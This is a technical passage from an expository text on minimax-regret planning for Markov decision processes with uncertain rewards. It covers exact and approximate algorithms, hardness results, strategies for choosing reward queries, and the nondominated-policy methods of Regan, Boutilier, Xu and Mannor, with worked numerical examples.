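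A planner who treats the steps separately misses this. The worst case for acting is x = −10 and the worst case for staying still is x = 10, so each step has a max regret of 10 whichever action the agent takes, and all four plans appear to have a max regret of 20. For the plan that acts once, that total requires x to change from −10 to 10 between the steps, which no reward function in the set allows. Letting rewards change between steps does not affect the result under maximin with independent intervals, because the adversary would choose the lower bounds at every step anyway.

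Regret breaks down into steps if the MDP is fixed. Rigter and colleagues later wrote it as a recursion in which each action adds the amount by which it falls short of the best action in that state. The difficulty arises only when an adversary chooses the rewards and must keep them the same throughout.

### Short lists of reward functions

If the reward set is a list r₁, …, r_k, the adversary can try every entry. The planner first solves k ordinary MDPs to find V*(r₁), …, V*(r_k), and then solves one linear program:

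Minimise δ

subject to V*(rᵢ) − rᵢ·f ≤ δ for i = 1, …, k, and f in F

This program has one more variable and k more constraints than ordinary planning. The same program is exact for a reward set with few vertices, because the adversary can always maximize regret by choosing a vertex.

Xu gives an example with a single decision. Action a has a reward between 0 and 3, and action b has a reward between 1 and 2, so the reward set is a rectangle with four vertices. Let p be the probability that the agent takes action a.

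| Reward for a | Reward for b | Best value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | p |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2p |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2(1 − p) |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 − p |

The linear program finds the smallest δ that is at least as large as all four regrets, which is δ = 1 at p = 1/2. Maximin selects b, which has the higher lower bound but a max regret of 2.

The amount of computation this approach needs depends on the reward dimension. Ten unknown parameters with independent intervals give 1,024 vertices, which is manageable, but thirty give about a billion. Aissi and colleagues make the corresponding point about choosing sets of items, where interval uncertainty adds little difficulty if only a few of the numbers are uncertain. For problems with many vertices but few nondominated policies, Xu and Mannor give another linear program, which mixes only those policies.

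The list method works only when all the reward functions share the same dynamics. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* covers uncertain MDPs whose transition probabilities may also differ. A policy can then have different occupancy frequencies in each MDP, so a single vector f cannot describe it.

The agent must also be able to randomise. Finding a route through a network is an MDP with deterministic transitions, and *On the robust shortest path problem* proves that finding the minimax-regret route is NP-hard even with two possible sets of costs and a network two nodes wide. Aissi and colleagues trace hardness results of this kind to the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

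A small MDP shows the connection. An agent goes left or right five times, with stakes of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Under one reward function only left pays, and under the other only right does. The best policy for either function earns 30. The agent's regret under each function is the total of the stakes on which it chose the direction that doesn't pay. Its max regret is the larger of these two totals, which is smallest when the stakes split evenly. Going left for 7 and 8 and right for 4, 5 and 6 gives a max regret of 15. With hundreds of large stakes, nobody knows a fast way to find out whether an even split exists. An agent that can randomise doesn't need to find out, because it can toss a fair coin each time, which in this example gives an expected regret of 15 under both functions.

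An algorithm can find routes reasonably quickly if the number of cost scenarios is fixed and the costs are small whole numbers. The route problem becomes strongly NP-hard if the number of scenarios is unlimited.

### Intervals when each step is taken or not

Mastin, Jaillet and Chin (2014) showed in *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* that randomising can also make interval rewards tractable. Their problems involve choosing a set of items with uncertain costs, such as a route. An agent's path through an MDP is also such a set if the MDP has one starting state, deterministic transitions and a finite horizon, and the agent can collect each unknown reward at most once.

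Without discounting, which only rescales the rewards, a deterministic rival policy's frequency g for a given step is 1 if it takes the step and 0 if it doesn't. The agent may randomise, so its frequency f can be anything from 0 to 1. The step's reward r lies between l and u, and the step adds r(g − f) to the agent's regret.

If the rival takes the step, g − f cannot be negative, so the adversary sets the reward to u and the step adds u(1 − f). If the rival doesn't take it, the adversary sets the reward to l and the step adds −lf. One linear formula gives both results:

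Contribution to regret = −lf + g [ u − f(u − l) ]

Only the second term depends on the rival. The planner can therefore find the agent's max regret without searching over vertices, by giving every step the adjusted reward u − f(u − l) and solving an ordinary planning problem for the rival. In the example with actions a and b and p = 1/2, the adjusted reward is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 for a and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for b, so the rival gets 1.5 either way. Subtracting the agent's value with both rewards at their lower bounds, which is 0.5, gives a max regret of 1, as before.

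The full problem is a linear program with one constraint for every possible rival, and there may be exponentially many rivals. Mastin and colleagues solve it with the ellipsoid algorithm, which can run without a list of every constraint as long as some procedure can check a proposed solution and return a violated constraint if there is one. The adjusted-reward calculation does this, so the minimax-regret problem can be solved quickly whenever the ordinary planning problem can.

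This method fails if transitions are random. Suppose the rival's frequency for a step can be 0, 0.3 or 0.8, depending on what it did earlier, while the agent's is 0.5. With l = 0 and u = 10, the step adds 0, 0 or 3 to the regret, respectively. The three points (frequency, regret) do not lie on a straight line, so no adjusted reward reproduces them. The same problem arises if the agent can repeat a step. The method therefore does not work for IRMDPs with interval rewards and random transitions, and Xu's hardness proof does not cover them either.

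Mastin and colleagues also prove that computing max regret is NP-hard for general convex sets of costs, even when the underlying problem is easy. This agrees with Xu's finding that links between rewards are a source of difficulty. Without randomisation, finding the minimax-regret route is strongly NP-hard even with interval costs, according to the survey. Intervals are not always harder than lists of scenarios, though. Choosing a fixed number of items from a larger collection, without randomising, is easy with interval costs but NP-hard with only two cost scenarios. Averbakh and Lebedev found the reverse for linear programs.

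### Settling for an approximation

These results concern exact solutions. For problems of choosing sets of items with interval costs, the survey describes an approximation by Kasperski and Zieliński that sets every cost to the midpoint of its interval and solves the ordinary problem once. The solution's max regret is at most twice the smallest possible. Mastin and colleagues show that, with intervals, randomising can at most halve the minimax regret, and it does halve it in the example with actions a and b.

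The midpoint guarantee carries over to any IRMDP with independent interval rewards, including one with random transitions. Let m be the midpoint reward function and h the best policy for it. Suppose h has its max regret under the reward function m + e, for which g is the best policy. Since the intervals are symmetric around m, the function m − e is in the reward set as well. Now take any policy f. Its max regret is at least (m + e)·(g − f), and also at least (m − e)·(h − f). Adding these two gives

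(m + e)·(g − h) + 2m·(h − f)

The first term is the max regret of h. The second cannot be negative, because h is the best policy for m. So twice the max regret of f is at least the max regret of h.

A Bayesian planner whose mean reward function is m would also choose h. For interval rewards, such a planner therefore gets within a factor of two of minimax regret by solving one ordinary MDP. Computing the maximum regret of h, however, requires solving the adversary's problem for h.

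Xu and Mannor offer an alternative that drops the worst case and puts a probability distribution on the reward set. A policy's regret is then a random quantity, and the planner minimises a weighted combination of its mean and its variance:

λ × mean regret + (1 − λ) × variance of regret, with λ between 0 and 1

Optimising the mean and variance of regret is much easier than minimising its maximum. V*(r) is hard to maximise over a whole set of reward functions, but computing it for a single r only requires solving an ordinary MDP. For each r, regret is linear in f, so its mean is linear in f and its variance is quadratic. The planner therefore has a convex quadratic program, which standard methods solve efficiently. It can estimate the program's coefficients by sampling reward functions, and Xu proves that the probability of missing the optimum by more than a given margin falls exponentially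 with the number of samples.

With λ = 1 this is the same as maximising expected value, because the average of V*(r) does not depend on the policy. With λ = 0 only the variance counts. In the act-or-stay example with x equal to either 10 or −1, the agent then acts with probability 10/11, which makes its regret 10/11 in both cases and the variance zero. This is also the minimax-regret choice. The two criteria do not always agree, since minimising variance alone would favour a certain regret of 5 over an even chance of 0 or 1. Intermediate values of λ avoid this extreme, but their effect depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward doubles the mean regret and quadruples the variance, so the same λ can select a different policy.

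## 2009: a first algorithm, and choosing reward questions by the regret that remains

Finding a minimax-regret policy for an MDP is NP-hard, but many small problems can still be solved in practice. In 2009 Regan and Boutilier gave an exact algorithm for small MDPs and a faster approximation. Their main aim was to decide which reward to ask a user about next. Computing a minimax-regret policy also produces an adversarial reward and the best policy under that reward. Together, the two policies indicate which unknown rewards still matter.

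### Adding constraints one at a time

The linear program for a short list of reward functions extends to a whole region 𝓡:

Minimise δ

subject to r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every g in F and every r in 𝓡, and f in F

The minimax regret optimization problem has infinitely many constraints. The only ones that matter pair a vertex of 𝓡 with the best policy at that vertex, but a box with hundreds of unknown rewards has far too many vertices to list. Regan and Boutilier therefore use constraint generation, which, like Inuiguchi and Sakawa's relaxation procedure, adds constraints only as they are needed. This is an application of Benders' decomposition (1962).

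Each round has two steps. The first solves the master program, which is the linear program above with only the constraints added so far, to get a policy f and a value δ. The second, called the subproblem, computes the max regret of f over all of 𝓡 and finds an adversarial reward. If the max regret equals δ, f satisfies every constraint, even those not yet added, and the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the constraint that f violates most, which is the one for the adversarial reward, and starts another round.

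In the act-or-stay example, the agent acts with probability p for a return of x, which lies between −1 and 10. Suppose the first master program contains only x = 10. Its constraint is 10(1 − p) ≤ δ, so the solution is to always act, with δ = 0. The subproblem then gives x = −1, where always acting has a regret of 1. This is more than δ, so the algorithm adds the constraint p ≤ δ. The next master solution makes the two regrets equal, and no x gives a larger regret, so the algorithm stops.

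| Round | Values of x in the master program | p | Master value δ | Max regret of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 and −1 | 10/11 | 10/11 | 10/11 |

The last two columns bound the minimax regret in every round. The master value is a lower bound, because adding the missing constraints could only raise it, and the max regret of f is an upper bound, because the planner could always choose f. The planner can therefore stop early and still know how far f's max regret might be from the lowest achievable. On 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, Regan and Boutilier found that the gap between the bounds shrank very quickly in the early rounds.

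They also found that the algorithm usually needs relatively few constraints. Xu's example with two actions shows why. The reward is between 0 and 3 for action a and between 1 and 2 for action b, which makes four vertices. Starting from the vertex where a is worth 3 and b is worth 1, the algorithm first chooses to always take action a. It then adds the vertex where a is worth 0 and b is worth 2, and stops at an equal mixture of the two actions. The mixture's regret is only half as large at the other two vertices, so the algorithm never needs to add them.

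### Finding the adversarial reward

The master program is barely harder than ordinary planning. Almost all the computing time goes into the subproblem, which chooses a reward function r and a rival policy g to maximise r·g − r·f. The term r·g multiplies one set of unknowns by another, so the problem is quadratic and not convex.

Regan and Boutilier avoid the product by describing the rival through its values instead of its occupancy frequencies. Let V(s) be the rival's expected discounted reward from state s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be the same quantity if the rival takes action a first. A variable I(s, a) is 1 if the rival's action in s is a, and 0 otherwise. The subproblem is then a mixed-integer program:

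Maximise Σ α(s) V(s) − r·f

subject to r in 𝓡 and, for every state s and action a,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(t | s, a) V(t), where the sum runs over t

V(s) ≥ Q(s, a)

V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(s, a) [1 − I(s, a)]

Σₐ I(s, a) = 1, with each I(s, a) equal to 0 or 1

The equation for Q defines Q, and the next line makes V(s) at least as large as the value of the best action. Those two conditions are enough for ordinary planning, which can solve an MDP by finding the smallest V that meets them. This program maximises V, so it also needs the constraint with M(s, a) to keep V from growing without limit. For the action that the rival takes, I(s, a) is 1, so V(s) has to equal Q(s, a). For every other action, M(s, a) is large enough that the constraint has no effect. Regan and Boutilier compute M(s, a) as the value of s with every reward at its upper bound, minus the value of taking a in s with every reward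 at its lower bound.

The solution gives an adversarial reward r and the rival's value under it, but not the rival's occupancy frequencies g. The master program doesn't need the frequencies, since it can use the rival's value in place of r·g.

Exact computation is difficult because it needs a 0-or-1 variable for every pair of state and action. Solution times grew faster than linearly with the number of states, and Regan and Boutilier concluded that exact computation was feasible only for small MDPs. Their approximation, the linear relaxation, lets each variable I(s, a) take any value from 0 to 1. This makes the subproblem a linear program, which is much quicker to solve but can yield the wrong reward function.

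In the act-or-stay example, an agent that tosses a fair coin has a max regret of 5, at x = 10, and a regret of 0.5 at x = −1. M is 11 for acting and 10 for staying still. If the rival's choice I has to be 0 or 1, its value V cannot exceed 0 at x = −1. If the program can set I to 10/21 for acting and 11/21 for staying still, both upper bounds on V loosen and V rises to 4.76. The apparent regret at x = −1 is then 4.76 + 0.5 = 5.26, which is more than the 5 at x = 10, so the relaxed program selects x = −1.

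Regan and Boutilier discard the inflated V, keep the reward function, and solve an ordinary MDP to find the rival's real value under it. For the coin-tossing agent this gives a regret of 0.5. Because the reward function belongs to 𝓡, the relaxation yields a lower bound on max regret, but only a lower bound, and here the max regret is ten times as large. The inflated figure of 5.26 is a valid upper bound, because loosening a constraint can never lower a maximum, but such bounds may be far too high.

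The same reasoning applies when the relaxation replaces the exact subproblem in constraint generation. Every constraint it adds is valid, so the master value never exceeds the minimax regret. But if the relaxation misses a violated constraint, the algorithm may stop too early and report a number lower than the policy's max regret, so the reported number is not a guaranteed upper bound.

In tests on random MDPs, the relaxation's estimate of minimax regret was off by well under 10% on average, and its error on max regret was small and did not grow with the number of states. Measuring these errors required the exact answer, so the tests cover only MDPs that the exact method could solve. Regan and Boutilier also tried alternating between two easier problems, finding the best rival for a fixed reward function and then the worst reward function for that rival. For the coin-tossing agent, this can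 get stuck at x = −1, just as an uphill search can. The relaxation performed as well as the alternating method in practice and was simpler.

### Questions that need only a yes or a no

If even the minimax-regret policy has an unacceptable max regret, the planner has to learn more about the rewards. Regan and Boutilier use bound queries of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", where b lies between the current bounds. If the reward set starts as a box, it remains a box after any answer.

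A bound query seems to require a person to put a number on a reward. Decision analysts get around this with a standard gamble, in which the person compares a sure outcome with a lottery between the best outcome and the worst. Suppose the best reward is 10 and the worst is −1. An even chance of either is worth 4.5 on average, so the question "Is x at least 4.5?" becomes "Would you rather have x for certain, or toss a coin between the best and the worst?" For a general b, the lottery should give the best outcome with probability

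(b − worst) / (best − worst)

The person states only a preference, and the planner supplies the numbers. Regan and Boutilier contrast this with earlier work by Delage and Mannor, whose queries asked for the reward itself. If someone cannot decide, the planner can take that as a sign that the reward is close to b. The planner can also ask about any state and action, whether or not the agent has been there, so it doesn't have to weigh collecting reward against exploring, as a reinforcement learner must when it sees rewards only where it goes.

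Standard gambles don't stop people from confusing immediate reward with long-term value. They also assume that people weigh lotteries by expected value on the reward scale. Hines and Larson (2010), in *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects*, examine what happens if people don't. Psychologists have found that people tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. For example, the question "Is x at least 0?" uses a lottery that gives 10 with probability 1/11 and −1 otherwise. Under the weighting function that Hines and Larson use, a chance of 1/11 counts as about 0.18, so the lottery seems worth about 0.96 instead of 0. A person for whom x is 0.5 prefers the lottery and answers no. The planner then takes x to be at most 0 and stays still with a supposed max regret of 0, although it is losing 0.5.

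Hines and Larson simulated users of this kind and asked standard gambles until the max regret was at most 0.01, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. The actual regret exceeded the supposed guarantee in 31.5% of runs, and by more than 0.1 in 12.5%. These rates are probably higher than for decisions in general, because they picked a decision that depends on probabilities close to 0 and 1, where the distortion matters most. Their remedy is a different type of question, designed so that the distortion cancels out. It took about 14 preliminary questions per user to set up.

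Wrong answers are a particular problem for bound queries because the planner cannot detect them. Since b always lies between the current bounds, either answer is consistent with the person's earlier answers. One mistake can remove the true reward function from the box, and no later bound query can restore it. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

### Which reward to ask about

Regan and Boutilier compare two rules for choosing the pair of state and action. Both start from the gap between the current bounds:

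Δ(s, a) = max over r in 𝓡 of r(s, a) − min over r in 𝓡 of r(s, a)

The rule called halve largest gap asks about the reward with the widest interval:

(s*, a*) = the pair with the largest Δ(s, a)

The current solution rule also takes account of how often the agent would collect the reward. Let f be the minimax-regret policy and g the best policy for its adversarial reward. The rule picks

(s*, a*) = the pair with the largest value of max { f(s, a) Δ(s, a), g(s, a) Δ(s, a) }

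Both rules then set b to the midpoint of the chosen interval, so that either answer halves it.

Suppose f takes action a once in state s and then action b forever in state t, with frequencies of 1 and 9 as before. If the gap is 6 for r(s, a) and 2 for r(t, b), halve largest gap selects r(s, a) for the next question. If we count only f's frequencies, the current solution rule scores r(s, a) at 6 and r(t, b) at 18, so it selects r(t, b), because an error of 2 repeated at every step affects the total reward more than an error of 6 made once.

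Halve largest gap has a simple guarantee. The occupancy frequencies of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ). Take the policy that is best when every reward is at its upper bound. No rival can earn more than this policy would earn at those upper bounds, and the policy's actual value falls short of that amount by at most the largest gap times 1/(1 − γ). Minimax regret is therefore at most that product. Halving every gap halves this limit, whatever the answers are, but it takes at least one question per reward, and many of those rewards may belong to states that no sensible policy would visit.

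The current solution rule skips any reward that neither f nor g collects, because changing such a reward would not affect r·g − r·f, the regret of f against g. As long as any regret remains, at least one reward has a positive score, so the rule always has a question to ask. To see why, suppose the bounds had fixed the value of every reward that f or g collects, and the minimax regret were still some positive δ. Then g would beat f by exactly δ under every reward function in the set. Since no policy beats f by more than δ, none could beat g, so the max regret of g would be 0 and f would not be the minimax-regret policy.

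The score is still a rough guide. If f and g collect the same reward equally often, that reward cancels out of r·g − r·f, but the rule may still rank it first because the score uses the larger of the two frequencies rather than their difference. An answer may also leave the minimax regret unchanged. Only a higher reward for f or a lower one for g is certain to reduce the regret between those two policies.

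The idea is still used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains agents on people's judgements of the agents' behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns against wasting questions on situations the current policy may never reach. The current solution rule also counts situations the rival policy would reach, since a better policy may well reach situations the current one doesn't.

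### Where to set the bound

The act-or-stay example has only one unknown, so both rules choose a question about x, and both set b to 4.5. If the answer is yes, the agent should act, and no regret remains. If the answer is no, x lies between −1 and 4.5, and the formula −LU/(U − L) gives a minimax regret of 4.5/5.5 = 9/11, down from 10/11 before the question.

Asking "Is x at least 0?" removes all the regret with one question. The agent acts if the answer is yes and stays still if it is no. Either way, its policy is certain to be optimal, although x may still be anywhere between 0 and 10 after a yes, or between −1 and 0 after a no. If x is really −1, the midpoint rule needs four questions to remove the regret. It asks about 4.5, 1.75, 0.375 and −0.3125, and the regret falls to 9/11, 7/11, 3/11 and then 0.

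The midpoint requires no calculation, but it is the best choice only by luck. In the three-car example, asking whether A was worth at least 55 left a regret of 5 after either answer. Asking about the midpoint, 57.5, would have left a regret of 7.5 if the answer was no.

In 2003, Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, had chosen b by the regret that would remain after each answer, for one-off decisions from a finite list. Raising b makes a yes more informative and a no less so, so the regret left after a yes can never rise and the regret left after a no can never fall. The worst-case regret is smallest where the two curves meet. For the act-or-stay agent, they meet at b = 0, where both are zero.

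This worst-case rule did badly in their simulations. In a bidding problem with 27 possible decisions and utilities between 0 and 1, it got stuck after at most five questions, with a guaranteed regret of about 0.8 on average. It gets stuck because, for every available question, at least one of the two answers may bring no immediate improvement, and the rule then gives no reason to ask any of them. Wang and Boutilier did much better by choosing questions by expected improvement, which weights the two answers by their probabilities. The guaranteed regret then fell below 0.1 within 20 questions, and they proved that this rule cannot get stuck while any regret remains.

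Minimax regret was supposed to avoid the need for a prior, but expected improvement requires one. Wang and Boutilier use the prior only to select questions, and the decision still minimises max regret over every reward function the answers allow. A poor prior may therefore waste some questions, but the guarantee still holds. Their rule is not fully optimal because it considers one question at a time, and a series of questions can be worth more than the same questions asked separately.

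The main obstacle to looking ahead in MDPs is the amount of computation. The planner must calculate minimax regret twice for each possible question, once for each answer. In the server problem that Regan and Boutilier tested, one calculation took up to three seconds even with the linear relaxation. Evaluating only the midpoint question for each of the 900 rewards could therefore take an hour and a half, and the planner would have to repeat the evaluation after every answer. The current solution rule needs only one calculation per question asked, and the planner also uses the result to get a policy and decide whether to stop.

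### Random MDPs

Regan and Boutilier first tested the rules on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The discount factor was 0.95, and each action could lead to only a few states. They drew a true reward for every state-action pair, placed an interval of random width around it, and had the computer answer the questions truthfully.

The experiment compared four procedures, which paired minimax-regret and maximin policies with each of the two rules for choosing questions. For maximin, the current solution rule weights the gaps by the frequencies of the maximin policy. After every question, Regan and Boutilier recorded the policy's worst-case value, its max regret, and its true regret, meaning its loss under the true reward function.

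Minimax regret with the current solution rule did best. Its max regret reached zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per unknown reward. Its true regret was close to zero before the fiftieth question, so many of the later questions helped prove that the policy was good but did little to improve it. Someone who didn't need the proof could have stopped much earlier, but would have had no way of knowing when, because true regret can be measured only in a simulation.

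When questioning with the current solution rule ended, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. Minimax regret with halve largest gap shrank them to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. Its questions gave more information about the reward function as a whole, but less of that information affected the choice of policy. The current solution rule asked no questions about most of the 1,000 state-action pairs across the 20 MDPs, and as many as eight about a few, enough to narrow an interval to 1/256 of its original width.

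More surprisingly, after the earliest stages, minimax regret with the current solution rule achieved a higher worst-case value than either maximin procedure, even though maximin policies maximise that value. A maximin policy has the highest worst-case value for a given reward set, but the minimax-regret procedure's questions had produced a better reward set. Maximin was ahead at the start, before the questions had made much difference.

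The act-or-stay example shows the effect in an extreme form. The maximin agent stays still because acting might return −1. Its policy never collects x, so the current solution rule gives x a score of zero, and the return from staying still is already certain. The agent therefore has nothing to ask and stays still forever, with a worst-case value of 0. The minimax-regret agent asks whether x is at least 4.5. If the answer is yes, it acts, and its worst-case value rises to 4.5. In the random MDPs, every reward was uncertain, so the maximin procedure always had something to ask, but its version of the rule ignored rewards that its cautious policy would not collect. The regret-guided procedure also asks about rewards that might make another policy better, and a favourable answer about one of those can raise the worst-case value considerably.

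The answers to these questions were simulated and contained no errors. Braziunas and Boutilier (2010), in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, tested the approach with 40 real users of a program that helps students find rental accommodation. They aimed to study whether people understand and accept minimax regret, and how well the questions work. Renting a flat is a one-off choice, though, and a flat's features are easier to picture than the immediate reward of one action in one state of an MDP.

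### Dividing resources between servers

The second test was the server problem with 900 unknown rewards. A state is the current division of the three resource units and the demand at each server, which has three possible levels. An action is a new division. The reward is the benefit the servers get from their resources, minus a penalty for taking units away from them. Demand changes at random, regardless of the agent's actions.

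In this problem the planner queries a machine. No simple formula gives the benefit a server gets from a given amount of resource, so the server has to calculate it by optimisation and simulation. Each answer takes a lot of computation, which is a good reason to ask few questions. Confusion about immediate reward and distorted views of probability are also less of a concern than with people.

Regan and Boutilier used the linear relaxation here. With the current solution rule, both max regret and true regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, fewer than one for every four state-action pairs. The questions covered 106.5 different pairs on average, or 12% of the 900. With the maximin version of the rule, they covered 68% of the pairs, and the results were worse on all three measures. The relaxation yields only lower bounds, so the reported max regret may be somewhat too low. True regret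 doesn't depend on that estimate, because it compares the policy directly with the best one for the true rewards.

The saving looks smaller given that, if the costs are known, 24 numbers determine all 900 rewards. Regan and Boutilier put a separate interval on each reward. But the total benefit is the sum of the two servers' benefits, and each server's benefit depends only on its own demand, which has three levels, and its own resources, which range from zero to three units. That makes 12 numbers per server. Two hundred questions are fewer than one per reward, but more than eight for each of the 24 numbers. A planner that used this structure could apply each answer to every state in which the server has the same demand and resources.

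In 2011, Regan and Boutilier tested rewards with such a structure in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*. They used bound queries and a version of the current solution rule to plan for a system that prompts people with dementia through everyday tasks such as washing their hands. The rewards cover finishing the task, making progress, delays, and the intrusiveness of each prompt, and they depend on only 12 unknown parameters. About 12 questions reduced the upper bound on max regret to 20% of its initial level, and about 60, or five per parameter, were enough to find the optimal policy. The answers were again simulated, but in practice a caregiver would have to give them.

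## 2010 to 2012: using the policies that are best for some possible reward

The exact algorithm of 2009 spends almost all its time on the mixed-integer program that finds the adversarial reward. In 2010 Regan and Boutilier replaced that program with a list of every policy that is optimal for at least one reward function in the reward set. Comparing the current policy with each policy on the list gives its max regret. The list can be very long, so much of the later work was about building it faster and finding out how much accuracy is lost by shortening it.

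### The only rivals that matter

A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in 𝓡. Suppose an agent chooses once among four options whose returns depend on an unknown x between 0 and 10.

| Option | Return | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | x is below 4 |
| B | 4 + 0.5x | x is between 4 and 8 |
| C | x | x is above 8 |
| D | 1.8 + 0.75x | never |

A, B and C are nondominated, and D is dominated. Choosing between B and C by a fair coin returns 2 + 0.75x on average, which is 0.2 more than D whatever x is. No single option beats D for every x, since D returns more than C when x is 5 and more than A or B when x is 9. For every dominated policy, some randomised policy does better under all the reward functions in the set, so a planner never needs a dominated policy.

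The adversary doesn't need one either. The rival that determines a policy's regret under r is the best policy for r, which is nondominated by definition. If Γ is the set of nondominated policies, then

Max regret(f) = max over g in Γ of [ max over r in 𝓡 of ( r·g − r·f ) ]

The expression is linear in r because g is fixed inside the brackets, unlike in the 2009 subproblem. The planner solves one small linear program for each g in Γ and takes the largest optimal value.

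A's advantage over option B is 2 − 0.5x, which reaches its maximum of 2 at x = 0. C's advantage over B is 0.5x − 4, which reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 10. The max regret of B is therefore 2. Adding D to the list would not change this, because D's largest advantage over B is 0.3, at x = 10, where C's is 1.

If 𝓡 is a box, the planner can solve these small problems by inspection. It sets each reward to its upper bound if g collects that reward more often than f does, and to its lower bound if g collects it less often. The planner needs a linear program when an inequality links several rewards, as happens after a user compares two policies.

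### One large program or many small ones

Xu and Mannor had already used nondominated policies in 2009, in a linear program that includes all of them at once. Its main difficulty is that the regret against each rival must stay below δ for infinitely many reward functions. Linear programming duality turns this into a finite number of conditions. For example, C's advantage over B is 0.5x − 4. Multiplying the bound x ≤ 10 by 0.5 proves that this advantage cannot exceed 1, so the single number 0.5 settles the matter for every x. In general, if the inequalities Ar ≤ b define 𝓡, the proof for a rival g is a vector z of multipliers, one for each inequality:

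z ≥ 0, Aᵀz = g − f, and b·z ≤ δ

Such a z exists exactly when f's regret against g never exceeds δ. The program minimises δ jointly over the policy, δ and all the multipliers.

This makes the program very large. An MDP with 7 states and 5 actions has 35 rewards, so a box of intervals needs 70 inequalities. With 1,000 nondominated policies, the program has 70,000 multipliers. The program also describes the agent's policy as a mixture of nondominated policies, with a probability for each. Regan and Boutilier tried using occupancy frequencies instead, which takes only 35 numbers here, but the multipliers remained and the program ran only slightly faster.

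They did much better by using the small linear programs inside constraint generation, which adds only the constraints that the current solution violates most. In tests on random MDPs with 3 to 7 states and 5 actions, this method took roughly a tenth of the time of the 2009 method, which used a mixed-integer program. Xu and Mannor's program took more than 100 seconds on MDPs with over 1,000 nondominated policies, and as the number of states grew, it became slower than even the mixed-integer method.

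The comparison covers only the regret calculation. The planner must also find the nondominated policies, and these tests show that even a tiny MDP can have more than a thousand of them if every reward varies independently.

### How πWitness builds the list

Regan and Boutilier had suggested in 2009 that methods for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs) might help. In a POMDP the agent cannot see which state it is in, so it has a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. Any plan's expected value is the average of its values across states, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. The best achievable value is therefore convex in the belief, just as V*(r) is convex in the reward function.

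Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra described the Witness algorithm for POMDPs in 1998. It keeps a list of plans and looks for a belief at which some new plan would beat everything on the list. That belief is a witness that the list is incomplete. πWitness, which Regan and Boutilier published in 2010, searches for a reward function instead of a belief.

A policy may have a huge number of alternatives, but πWitness examines only small changes to policies it already has. Let f be a policy on the list, and let h be the policy that follows f except that it takes action a first if the agent starts in state s. If f is not optimal for some r, at least one such change improves it under r, provided that every state has some chance of being the starting state.

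That is enough to detect any gap in the list. Suppose the list contains no optimal policy for some reward r, and let f be the best policy on the list under r. Since f is not optimal, one of its changed versions, h, has a higher value under r. Since f is the best on the list, h also beats every other listed policy under r.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Choose any reward function in 𝓡, solve the ordinary MDP, and put the optimal policy on the list.
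2. Take a policy f from the list whose changes are still unchecked. For each state and action, compute the occupancy frequencies of the changed policy h.
3. Search for a reward function at which h beats the whole list, by solving a linear program: maximise δ, subject to r·h − r·f′ ≥ δ for every f′ on the list, with r in 𝓡.
4. If δ is positive, r is a witness. Solve the ordinary MDP with rewards r and add its optimal policy to the list. Repeat step 3 with the same h until no witness remains.
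5. Stop after checking every change to every policy on the list.

In the example with four options, suppose the algorithm starts at x = 0 and lists A. It then tries changing A to B. B's lead over A is largest at x = 10, so that point is a witness. C is the best option there, so the algorithm adds C instead of B. It tries B again, against both A and C, and finds a lead of 1 at x = 6, where B is the best option, so it adds B. Changing A to D produces no witness, because D trails the best listed option by at least 0.2 everywhere. Changing B or C to another option produces no witness either, and the algorithm stops with A, B and C.

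Every witness adds a new nondominated policy, so the algorithm solves one ordinary MDP per policy. For each policy, it also uses a linear program to check every state and action, with one constraint for each policy on the list. The total running time is polynomial in the number of states, actions, reward constraints and nondominated policies. Minimax regret is therefore tractable for any class of MDPs in which the number of nondominated policies is at most polynomial in the problem's size. This is consistent with Xu's hardness proof, whose MDPs have n states with two actions each and can have up to 2ⁿ nondominated policies.

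### How long the list gets

The number of nondominated policies depends much more on the reward dimension than on the number of states. Regan and Boutilier first varied the number of states from 4 to 64 while the reward depended on two yes-or-no features of the state. The average number of nondominated policies rose from 3.5 to 11.3, and the average running time of πWitness rose from 0.06 to 4.9 seconds.

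They then kept the number of states at 64 and gave the reward one to four features, each with two unknown parameters. The last column below gives the number of vertices of a box with one dimension per unknown parameter.

| Reward dimension | Average nondominated policies | Average running time | Vertices of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 seconds | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 seconds | 16 |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes | 64 |
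| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours | 256 |

The number of policies varied widely between MDPs. With eight parameters, the standard deviation was 5,514, almost as large as the average.

For dimensions 6 and 8, the box has far fewer vertices than the MDP has nondominated policies. A planner with eight unknown parameters could therefore find the exact minimax regret by solving 256 ordinary MDPs and one linear program, without using πWitness. If the planner only has to choose a policy once, listing the vertices is the better method for reward sets like these.

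The list of policies becomes more useful once a user starts answering questions. Each answer shrinks the set of possible rewards, and any policy that is optimal for a reward function in the smaller set was already optimal for it in the larger one. A complete list built before the first question therefore stays complete after every answer. The vertices of the reward set, however, do change. If the set is a box, an answer that tightens one bound moves half of them. Other kinds of answer cut the box at an angle, and the resulting shape may have many more vertices.

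### Leaving policies out

A planner can also work with part of the list. Let Γ̃ be a subset of Γ, and let Ṽ(r) be the highest value that any policy in Γ̃ achieves under r. The error of the subset is its largest shortfall from the true optimum:

ε = max over r in 𝓡 of [ V*(r) − Ṽ(r) ]

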